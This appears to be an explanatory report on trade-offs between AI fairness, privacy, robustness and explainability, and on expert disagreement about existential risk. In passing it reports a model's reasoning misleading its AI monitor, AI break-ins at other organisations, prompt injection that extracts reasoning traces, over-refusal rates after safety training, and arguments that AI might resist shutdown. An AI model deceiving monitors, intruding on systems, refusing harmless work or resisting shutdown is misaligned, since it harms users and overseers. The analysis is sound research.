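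Funding for work on present harms has grown too. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced that ten American foundations would jointly spend that sum over five years. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the first recipients include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded. Each received $500,000. The Ford Foundation had already increased its own support for DAIR, from $1 million over three years in 2021 to $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement.

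The fund averages $100 million a year, so the three safety funders expect to give about sixteen times as much in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the fund also pays for journalism and education, and public money supports the regulators who handle privacy and discrimination. The gap is large, but it is not evidence that money moved from one cause to the other.

What is known about the donors suggests that most AI safety funding was not diverted from work on present harms. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the big safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence has not yet brought in much money from new donors. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace this funding to a distinct community with roots in effective altruism and related movements. AI safety is one of about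 a dozen causes that Coefficient Giving funds. Without a concern about extinction risk, it might well have spent the money on another of those causes rather than on audits of lending software. However, nobody can observe what donors would otherwise have done, and no published study appears to have traced individual donors from one field to the other.

AI safety could draw staff away from work on bias even if donors don't move their money. A graduate who can test language models might prefer to work on bias but take a job in AI safety because that is where the vacancies are. Groups that work on bias would then have to pay more or hire less experienced people. This seems plausible given the size of the funding gap, but there are no comparable public figures on how many researchers have switched.

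Concern about existential risk and concern about present harms can grow at the same time, and so can charitable funding for both. But when a budget is fixed, spending more on one means spending less on the other. Suppose a regulator has 20 people who can test AI models, all working on bias. If legislators order it to test for loss of control as well but provide no extra money, moving five testers to the new task leaves 15 on bias. If legislators pay for five more testers, the work on bias need not shrink.

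A written mandate can force an organisation to choose between existential risk and present harms even when it has plenty of money. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias from its remit, so a larger budget would not by itself get its testers working on bias again. Ministers would have to change the remit or give the work to another body.

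## Where do the five goals conflict, and where do they help one another?

Fixing one problem in a model can make another worse, even if the regulator has plenty of money and a broad mandate. A few of these conflicts are mathematical, so no engineer can remove them. Most arise from particular methods, and better methods may reduce them. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found the best-known conflicts in small models that classified images or scored records. Later tests on large language models suggest that some of these conflicts persist and others have changed form. A few have not been tested in these larger models.

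### Two fairness tests that the bank can't both pass

The strictest conflict lies within a single goal, the reduction of bias. Suppose the bank lends in two districts and refuses everyone its model flags as a likely defaulter. A regulator might require a flag to be equally accurate in both districts, which statisticians call predictive parity. It might also require error rate balance, meaning that the model wrongly flags the same share of reliable borrowers in each district and misses the same share of defaulters. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a model can't do both if the districts' default rates differ, apart from trivial cases such as a model that never flags a reliable borrower. The proof rests on one identity:

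FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a district's applicants who would default. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged applicants who would default. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters the model misses, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of reliable borrowers it flags.

The identity follows from counting applicants. In a district where half of 1,000 applicants would default, a model with an FNR of 0.2 catches 400 of the 500 defaulters. With a PPV of 0.8, those 400 make up 80% of everyone it flags, so it flags 500 people, including 100 of the 500 reliable borrowers, or 20%. In the other district, only 200 of 1,000 applicants would default. With the same PPV and FNR, the model catches 160 of them and flags 200 people, including 40 of the 800 reliable borrowers, or 5%. A reliable borrower in the first district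 is therefore four times as likely to be refused, although a flag is equally accurate in both.

The bank can shift this unfairness from one measure to another. To lower the false alarm rate in the first district to 5% without changing the PPV, it would have to miss 80% of the defaulters there. If it gave both districts a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 20%, then 94% of the people it flagged in the first district would default, against 80% in the second. A more accurate model would narrow the gap in false alarm rates. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05 in both districts, the rates would be 5% in the first and 1.25% in the second.

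This was the issue in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because those rates differed, a score that passed Northpointe's test had to fail ProPublica's.

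Officials therefore have to decide who should bear a model's mistakes, a question they can't settle with statistics. But the identity creates no conflict when two groups are equally likely to repay, so a bank can't use it to justify approving such groups at different rates. Differences in default rates may also reflect past treatment. If the bank charged one district higher interest, more borrowers there probably defaulted as a result.

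### Why privacy can cost small groups more

Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much a trained model can depend on any one person's data. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of models that the training might produce,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance. Ignoring δ, adding your record can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. This factor is about 1.11 if ε is 0.1 and 7.4 if ε is 2. A small ε makes membership inference hard, because the model would probably have come out much the same without your record.

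Engineers usually achieve this by altering gradients, the adjustments to the model computed from each training example. They clip every gradient to a maximum size and then add random noise to the total. The model learns common cases early, so their gradients soon become small. Unusual cases keep producing large gradients, which lose the most from clipping. Each batch of data also contains few unusual cases, so the noise can obscure what they have in common.

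In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) cut the number of handwritten 8s in a set of training digits from 5,851 to 500. An ordinary model still recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, but one trained with differential privacy recognised only 77% of 8s and 98% of 2s. Clipping gradients without adding noise left accuracy on the 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from combining the two. The formal privacy guarantee was loose, because the ε of 6.23 allows one record to make a given training result about 500 times more likely. Privacy also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in standard English.

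Part of this loss of accuracy follows from the definition of differential privacy. If ε is 0.1, removing three people can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.35, so the model can't learn much that is true of those three people alone. The limit is far looser for a group of several hundred, which gives engineers more room to improve accuracy. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) was an early attempt to prevent the unequal loss. It also points out that a well-known definition of fairness by Dwork and colleagues generalises differential privacy. Their definition requires similar people to receive similar treatment, much as differential privacy requires similar datasets to produce similar models.

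There is little evidence on large language models because hardly any have been trained with differential privacy from the start. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, knew of only one that was publicly available, Google's VaultGemma-1B, with an ε of 2. They tested it on pairs of sentences, one of which contained a stereotype. It rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in about 58% of pairs, compared with 63% and 64% for two similar models trained without differential privacy. A neutral model would score 50%.

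That looks like privacy reducing bias, but the advantage did not carry over reliably to text the models wrote. All three models did little better than guessing when they judged German credit applications, so the test could not show whether privacy had harmed anyone. A preference for stereotypes is also different from poor accuracy for a small group, so the 2019 result remains largely untested for these models. Tenorio and colleagues also cite research in which adding differential privacy during fine-tuning, when developers later adapt a model to a task, made stereotyped output more common.

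### The price of withstanding attacks

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a model robust. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ (theta) that minimise the average loss L, a measure of how wrong the model is on inputs x with correct answers y. Adversarial training minimises the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: the average of [max over c in C of L(x + c, y; θ)]

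Here c is a change to the input and C is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as raising a stated income by up to 5%. At each step, the computer searches for the most damaging change to each example, then adjusts the model to do better on the altered version.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows why defending a model against adversarial attacks can make it worse at its ordinary job. In a loan version of the paper's example, one verified field, perhaps repayment history, points to the right answer 95% of the time. Hundreds of other fields are each only weakly predictive, but together they are right more than 99% of the time. An applicant can change each of these weaker fields slightly, and the combined changes make them point to the wrong answer. The paper proves that, with data like this, any model that is at least 99% accurate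 on honest applicants is at most 19% accurate under attack. A model that relies on the verified field is 95% accurate in both cases, so the bank has to give up at least four percentage points of accuracy on honest applicants to be safe.

The theorem applies only to data with this structure. Adversarial training sometimes made models more accurate when training data were scarce. The bank can also shrink the set C by verifying more fields.

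Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy more for some classes than for others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models to sort small photographs into ten classes. Adversarial training raised the error rate on cats, which were already harder to recognise, from 11.3% to 34.8%, but on cars only from 1.8% to 6.1%. Cats also gained less protection, since under attack the robust model still misclassified 82.7% of them, compared with 34.3% of cars. In a simplified case with two classes, Xu and colleagues proved that adversarial training moves the dividing line in favour of the class whose members are more alike. A lending model might likewise become less accurate for a district whose borrowers have unusually varied finances, though results from photographs can't establish this. Xu and colleagues also proposed a remedy that limits how far the error for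 any class may exceed the average.

Developers make a chatbot more robust by training it on prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The usual drawback is that it may then refuse harmless requests too. After such adversarial training, the model in *CHASE* (2026) refused more than 70% of harmless prompts that used figurative language, asked about the privacy of fictional characters, or set a safe request in a game or story, but it answered most of the harmless factual prompts. Novelists and game designers would therefore be refused more often than people who ask plain questions.

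Other methods have avoided much of this loss of usefulness. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an addition to existing training that cut the success rate of attacks in one test from about 3.1% to 1.25%, while the average usefulness score rose from 80.7% to 83.2%. The training in *AdvChain* (2025) changed mathematics and coding scores by no more than about two points and produced fewer needless refusals than conventional safety training.

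*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. A model that refuses more is therefore not necessarily safer. But these models came from developers with different skills and methods, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when one developer makes one model stricter.

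Some conflict will probably remain there. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found that the harmless prompts models wrongly refuse lie close to malicious ones in the models' internal representations. A filter strict enough to stop the malicious prompts will tend to block the harmless ones close to them too.

### What an explanation gives away

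An explanation can reveal whether a person's data was used in training. Many explanations give numbers for how strongly each field pushed the result one way or the other. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) noticed that training moves a model's dividing line away from the records it learns from. The numbers tend to vary less for records far from the line than for those near it. An attacker who already has a person's record could therefore ask for an explanation and, if the numbers vary little, guess that the record was in the training data. The signal depends on the data, and it vanished in tests with few fields.

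Another type of explanation shows the past cases that most influenced a decision. This reveals training records directly, and in some tests Shokri and colleagues reconstructed almost the entire dataset. The records of minorities were at particular risk because unusual cases have more influence on a model. Some explanation methods leaked less, but their explanations were less reliable.

For the bank, the most relevant explanation is a letter with a sentence like "with €3,000 less card debt you would have passed", which shows the applicant how far they were from the dividing line. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations and concluded that no type is dangerous in every setting. In one of the attacks, Pawelczyk and colleagues used such distances on data about home-equity loans. They identified 5.1% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of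 the others. Guessing would have identified 1% of the training records at the same error rate. In several tests on two other datasets, they did hardly better than guessing. How much a letter reveals about the training data therefore depends on the data and on how the bank generates its explanations.

A stolen explanation letter may be the greater danger. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks that use another customer's explanation to reconstruct that customer's private data, even if the data was never used for training. If the model is a simple weighted sum and the explanation gives each field's exact contribution, the attacker can recover the data without error. The bank can reduce this risk by rounding the figures and storing explanations as securely as applications. One set of defences in the review, which trims explanations and adds noise, cut membership leaks by 46.5% to 95% while making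 the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average.

Explanations can also weaken robustness. Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 queries to a model that explained its decisions in this way to train a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. A dishonest applicant could test invented figures on the copy until a set passed. *Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (2025) raises a similar worry about a language model that grades companies' privacy policies. The better the model explains its grades, the more easily a company can reword its policy to get a higher grade without protecting anybody's data.

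Making a model robust can in turn make it leak more about its training data. Adversarial training makes a model's answers stable around each training record but not necessarily around new ones, so the training records stand out. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested six defences, and all of them made it easier to infer whether a record was in the training data (membership inference). They defined an attacker's advantage as twice the amount by which the attacker's accuracy exceeds 50%, so an attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 20%. On photographs of faces, the advantage was up to 4.5 times as large against a robust model as against an ordinary one.

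### Leaks from language models

How much a language model leaks about its training data depends on the stage of training. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text and use most of it only a few times, so a single document leaves little trace. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) found that even strong attacks scored below 0.7 in practical settings, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning uses far less data and often repeats it. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models are consistently much more exposed to such attacks. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its customers' letters should therefore worry more than the company that trained the original model. Neither study tested whether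 adversarial training makes the leak worse, as it did for image models in 2019.

The nearest modern parallel is an attack on safety classifiers, separate models that check users' messages for harmful requests or signs of distress. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on research datasets, then attacked them using ambiguous conversations, because a confident prediction on one of those suggests that the classifier has memorised it. From a classifier trained to spot people who might need emotional support, they recovered 19% of the conversations labelled as distressed, with a false alarm rate of 5%. That was about 3.5 times as many as a leading attack recovered without this targeting. The result shows that a safeguard can endanger the people whose conversations were used to train it, though it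 doesn't mean that an attacker could identify 19% of a real company's vulnerable users. Adding noise to the classifier's output greatly reduced the risk, but filtering the training conversations by content did not.

Reasoning traces, the working that many models write before they answer, can leak private information from the prompt, such as a customer's file, rather than from training data. They are the closest thing most users get to an explanation, though they may not reflect what produced the answer. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) told models to replace personal details in their reasoning with placeholders. Most models did so in about 1% of traces or fewer, and private details appeared in between 19% and 78% of traces, depending on the model. When the researchers made three models reason six times as long, the final answers became about 10 percentage points more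 private, but the share of traces containing private details rose by about 12 points.

This problem persists in newer models. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), between 3% and 49% of replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B cut the share of answers that leaked from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked something in the reasoning, the answer or both. An instruction not to repeat personal data made no significant difference. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found the same additional leak in agents that combine information from several tools.

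Preventing loss of control can also conflict with privacy, because developers read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour. The more traces they store and share for that purpose, the more personal data they have to protect.

### Work that serves several goals

Green and colleagues extracted the hidden reasoning with a simple prompt injection. A defence against that attack would protect the customer's file, and might also stop a criminal from hijacking an agent or persuading a model to help with a weapon. Here the same work improves robustness, privacy and protection against catastrophic misuse.

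Robustness also helps with bias and explainability. *FLEX* (2025) tested language models with adversarial instructions and found that ordinary fairness tests can miss biases that a hostile or merely awkward prompt brings out. Regulators checking whether a chatbot is fair should therefore borrow some methods from security testers. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust image models were easier to understand. The pixels that most affected a robust model's result matched what a person would notice in the picture much better than those that most affected an ordinary model's result.

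Differential privacy gives some protection against poisoning, because the inequality that limits what one honest record can reveal also limits what one planted record can do. The protection weakens quickly as the attacker plants more records. An ε of 2 gives no protection against ten planted records, because they could multiply the odds of a result by e^20, or almost 500 million.

Interpretability could help with the widest range of problems. An engineer might use the same techniques to discover that a loan model treats postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity and that an agent is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. In both cases, the problem may be visible inside the model even though the outputs look normal. Evidence from 2026 shows that the methods are still far from doing this reliably. Anthropic used models' internal activity to help explain their break-ins at other organisations, but only after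 the event, when investigators already knew which actions to examine. Current methods can't yet certify that a model has no hidden goal, because a search that finds nothing may have missed it.

Reading a model's reasoning is an unreliable way to monitor it. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the AI monitor that read it, and reasoning traces can also leak customers' data.

A bank could use a language model to turn a technical list of factors into a readable letter for every applicant, but some groups could get worse explanations than others. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested five language models on four datasets about high-stakes decisions. Their explanations differed between social groups in accuracy, tone and which factors they covered. Neither hiding details such as sex or ethnicity from the language model nor paying for a more accurate one removed every source of these differences.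 A bank could avoid sending applicants' data to another company by running a smaller model on its own computers, but the smaller models wrote less accurate explanations.

Audits are useful for all five goals and can begin before interpretability improves. An audit team with access to the loan model could change an applicant's recorded ethnicity to test for bias, check whether the refusal letters give the real reasons, try a membership inference attack, and alter fields as a fraudster would. The same team could test whether an AI agent evades oversight. These tests would share staff, secure computers and legal access, but each is separate work, and a team hired to look for security holes is unlikely to notice bias. Audits can also conflict with privacy, because comparing refusal rates between ethnic groups requires data on ethnicity, which a privacy officer might prefer the bank not to hold.

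Incident reports can serve all five goals at once. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page cause a bank's AI agent to email loan files to a stranger. A good report would describe the attack, list whose data was leaked and whether one group suffered more than others, and explain to customers what had happened. It would also record whether the agent had exceeded its permissions, which would matter most to researchers who study loss of control. Regulators may need to keep some details confidential until other companies have fixed the same weakness.

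The table covers each pair of goals, starting with the conflict between fairness measures. Better engineering cannot remove a mathematical limit when its stated conditions hold. Most of the conflicts have no such general limit, which is a reason to test for several problems together before giving up on one of them.

| Goals | Relation | Mathematical limit | Engineering costs and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
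| Bias: predictive parity and equal error rates | conflict | yes, if default rates differ and some flags are wrong | better predictions narrow the gap |
| Privacy and bias | conflict in small models; unclear in language models | yes, for groups of a few people under strict privacy | clipping and noise cost small groups accuracy |
| Robustness and bias | conflict in training; help in testing | only for some kinds of data | uneven errors or refusals; attacks reveal hidden bias |
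| Explainability and privacy | conflict | exact recovery of data in some simple models | noise, rounding and secure storage reduce leaks |
| Robustness and privacy | conflict in training; help in use | none known in general | training records stand out; defences stop data theft |
| Explainability and robustness | conflict and help | none known in general | explanations help attackers copy models; robust image models are easier to read |
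| Explainability and bias | help | none known | explanations can expose bias, but their quality may differ between groups |
| Explainability and existential risk | help, so far limited | none known | interpretability helps after incidents but can't rule out hidden goals |
| Robustness and existential risk | help | none known | defences hinder misuse and hijacking; some cause needless refusals |
| Privacy and existential risk | unclear | none known | monitoring collects personal data; better security protects both |
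| Bias and existential risk | unclear | none known | shared audits help; little direct evidence on other effects |

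## Why do experts still disagree, and what has been tried to bring them together?

One audit team could test a model both for bias and for signs that it evades oversight, but experts still disagree about which test matters more. Better evidence could settle some of their disagreements, such as how soon AI will outperform people at most jobs, but not how much extra weight to give to harm to people who are already badly off.

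The Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that its experts' disagreement about who is vulnerable to each risk was largely factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed, while their disagreement about who is responsible was largely about values. If several companies' AI agents together caused a market crash, and all of them ran on computers rented from one supplier, investigators could establish exactly what happened and still disagree about whether the supplier should pay, because people differ in how much blame they attach to distant causes. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" more finely, into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones.

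### How soon, and how capable?

Disagreements about the pace of AI are the easiest to settle, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions from the institute's 2022 tournament with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

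The group that worried less about extinction had also underestimated AI progress more. That doesn't necessarily make the experts' extinction forecasts more trustworthy. When the Forecasting Research Institute looked at individuals, it found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and views on existential risk. Many of those questions were about subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons, so accuracy on them is a weak test of anyone's judgement about AI.

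By spring 2026, experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when most of its panel would accept that AGI exists, defining AGI as an affordable system that outperforms a top-10% professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both groups gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates may be too late. Both groups expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three and a half hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos could do so on tasks of just over three hours.

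Experts think an AI catastrophe is more likely if AI progresses quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for the chance, by 2100, of an AI-related disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI were still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it could match or surpass the best humans by then. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a much larger one.

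Two experts who disagreed only about the pace of AI might therefore differ by a factor of about five. Some experts differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so most of their disagreement must have other sources. One is how they interpret measurements. METR (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, which it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute because people interpreted the same tests of AI's research ability so differently. Some think AI that could automate AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt the effect would be so dramatic.

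### Evidence without a precedent

Nobody has observed AI causing human extinction, so experts have to decide what else can count as evidence. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses a die to explain why this is hard. You know that one face has a star and two are blank, but you can't see the other three. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you might say one in six, because you know of only one star. With the same information, you might say four in six when asked whether a star could come up, because as many as four faces could have one.

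CSET argues that uncertainty about AI is mostly this kind of ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability may express it poorly. Some mathematical methods instead report both "belief", the share the evidence supports (1/6), and "plausibility", the share it can't rule out (4/6). A minister who hears one adviser put the risk at 17% and another at 67% might conclude that one of them is incompetent. If the minister saw both numbers as a range, it would be clear that the advisers may know the same things, and that it would be worth paying to inspect the hidden faces.

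The minister can't decide what to do from the range alone while the uncertainty remains. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want a stronger justification for restricting people over harms nobody has demonstrated, would probably give more weight to the lower number, while someone concerned mainly with irreversible harm would give more weight to the higher one. Research can narrow the range, but how cautious to be within it depends on values.

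### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could bring the two sides together. They ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, with eleven participants who were concerned about AI and eleven who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, referred by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and by the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

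The main question was about AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI rule would not count. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 25% | 0.10% |
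| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outthinks humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The groups moved slightly closer, but many participants didn't think the discussion was the reason. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

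The sceptics also expected powerful AI to arrive. The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards: how long AI would take to far surpass humans at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Much of the dispute was about speed. The two groups' dates for when AI would take over from humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart.

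The researchers also asked participants to look for cruxes, near-term events that would change their minds about the long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates how informative a good crux would be with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. Their estimate falls to 6.2% if the event happens and rises to 29.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, these two estimates still average 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7). They must, because anyone who expected future evidence to lower their estimate on average should lower it now.

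One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and the break-ins of 2026 are demonstrations of that sort. But the investigators of Anthropic's incidents found no model trying to resist shutdown, so each side can still cite the break-ins in its favour.

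The groups' disagreements on specific questions reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the observation that newly arriving species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to many large mammals. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A small difference in trust at each step can greatly change how likely the conclusion seems. If an argument has five independent steps, the chance that all of them hold is about 33% if you think each is 80% likely, but about 3% if you think each is 50% likely.

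Even so, the sceptics did not see their low estimates as a reason to do nothing. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. The two sides might therefore agree on some laws decades before they agree on how large the risk is.

The project had only 22 participants, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed, so it can't show how the average expert would respond to such a discussion. Views also move slowly in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said the answer was "complicated", often because the work had shown when each side's theory applied.

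### Would more reading help?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested whether many AI experts dismiss existential risk because they have never studied the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academic researchers, and only about ten worked in AI safety.

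Answers tended to cluster around two views. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. People who saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. On average, safety researchers strongly disagreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5), while academics were close to neutral (2.93).

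Many respondents did not know the field's basic vocabulary. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" (the usual argument for why AI would resist shutdown) well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

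Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than from rejecting the arguments, but the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23²). People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. The safety researchers, most of whom came through an AI safety fellowship, would know the terms from their jobs.

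The survey also included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short passages (three warnings about AI or other technologies and one ordinary news article) and then rated the same statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read can't teach much, and only 87 people got that far, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

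Respondents agreed more than the two clusters suggest. About 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Yet 43% said that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so some respondents evidently think the risks deserve attention but are exaggerated.

The Harvard event in March 2026 had a larger effect, mainly on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that nine of the 15 people who had known little about the arguments raised their estimates of the risk after the talk, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, and the speaker, Nate Soares, co-wrote the study, but the findings fit the other evidence that people with settled views of the arguments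 seldom change them much after hearing the arguments again.

### Whose harm counts for more

Some experts would disagree even if they shared every forecast. Suppose a regulator can prevent either 1,000 wrongful loan refusals spread evenly across the country, or 700 in one district where banks have turned families away for generations. Someone who counts every refusal equally will choose to prevent the 1,000, while someone who gives each refusal in that district 1.5 times the weight will choose the 700, which then count as 1,050. Data can show which families the banks refused, but not which weight is right.

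An official who discounts future lives by 1% a year counts a life saved a century from now as about 0.37 of a life saved today, and one saved in 500 years as less than 0.01, while an official who doesn't discount counts them all equally. Economists have good reason to discount future money, because money held today can earn interest, but that reasoning doesn't obviously apply to lives.

People who work on bias often argue that if society has to remove every speculative danger before it deals with discrimination, the victims of discrimination may wait forever. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this "deferred justice" in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. It is a strong objection to putting off present harms until the risk of extinction has gone, but a weaker one against a government that spends part of its budget on each.

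Concern about unequal harm can also be a reason to prioritise existential risk. If a few companies in rich countries take a 1% risk of killing everyone, farmers in Malawi bear that risk without a vote on it and perhaps with little of the profit. An egalitarian could reasonably object to that as much as to a biased loan model.

### Two research communities

Experts also disagree about whom to trust to set the agenda. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the people who work on existential risk from AI and the institutions that connect them. They examined online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A computer science student might join a reading group, discover the forums there, take career advice from the same network and end up building language models at a technology company. By then, the student's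 friends, employer and reading might all come from one community.

Ahmed and colleagues call this an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns of a monoculture, in which a fairly small group with its own jargon relies heavily on trust and reputation while having great influence on policy. It proposes requiring researchers to document their work and disclose adversarial test results so that outsiders can check them. This would help with claims about how a model behaves, but not with who should decide whether extinction matters more than bias, a political question that no research community has a special right to answer.

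The insularity partly came from a choice to work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Peer review, for example, is slow, but it makes researchers answer critics they did not choose.

Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics researchers in depth, so their work can't show that the safety community is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller compared the two communities by looking at who writes papers with whom. They started with about 102,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and picked out 6,442 on AI safety or ethics using keywords and a language model. They classed 45% of these as purely safety, 46% as purely ethics and 9% as mixed.

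Among authors with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same camp. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. A chain of five or fewer collaborations linked only 16.9% of pairs made up of one researcher from each camp, compared with the 21.5% expected if the camp labels had been random.

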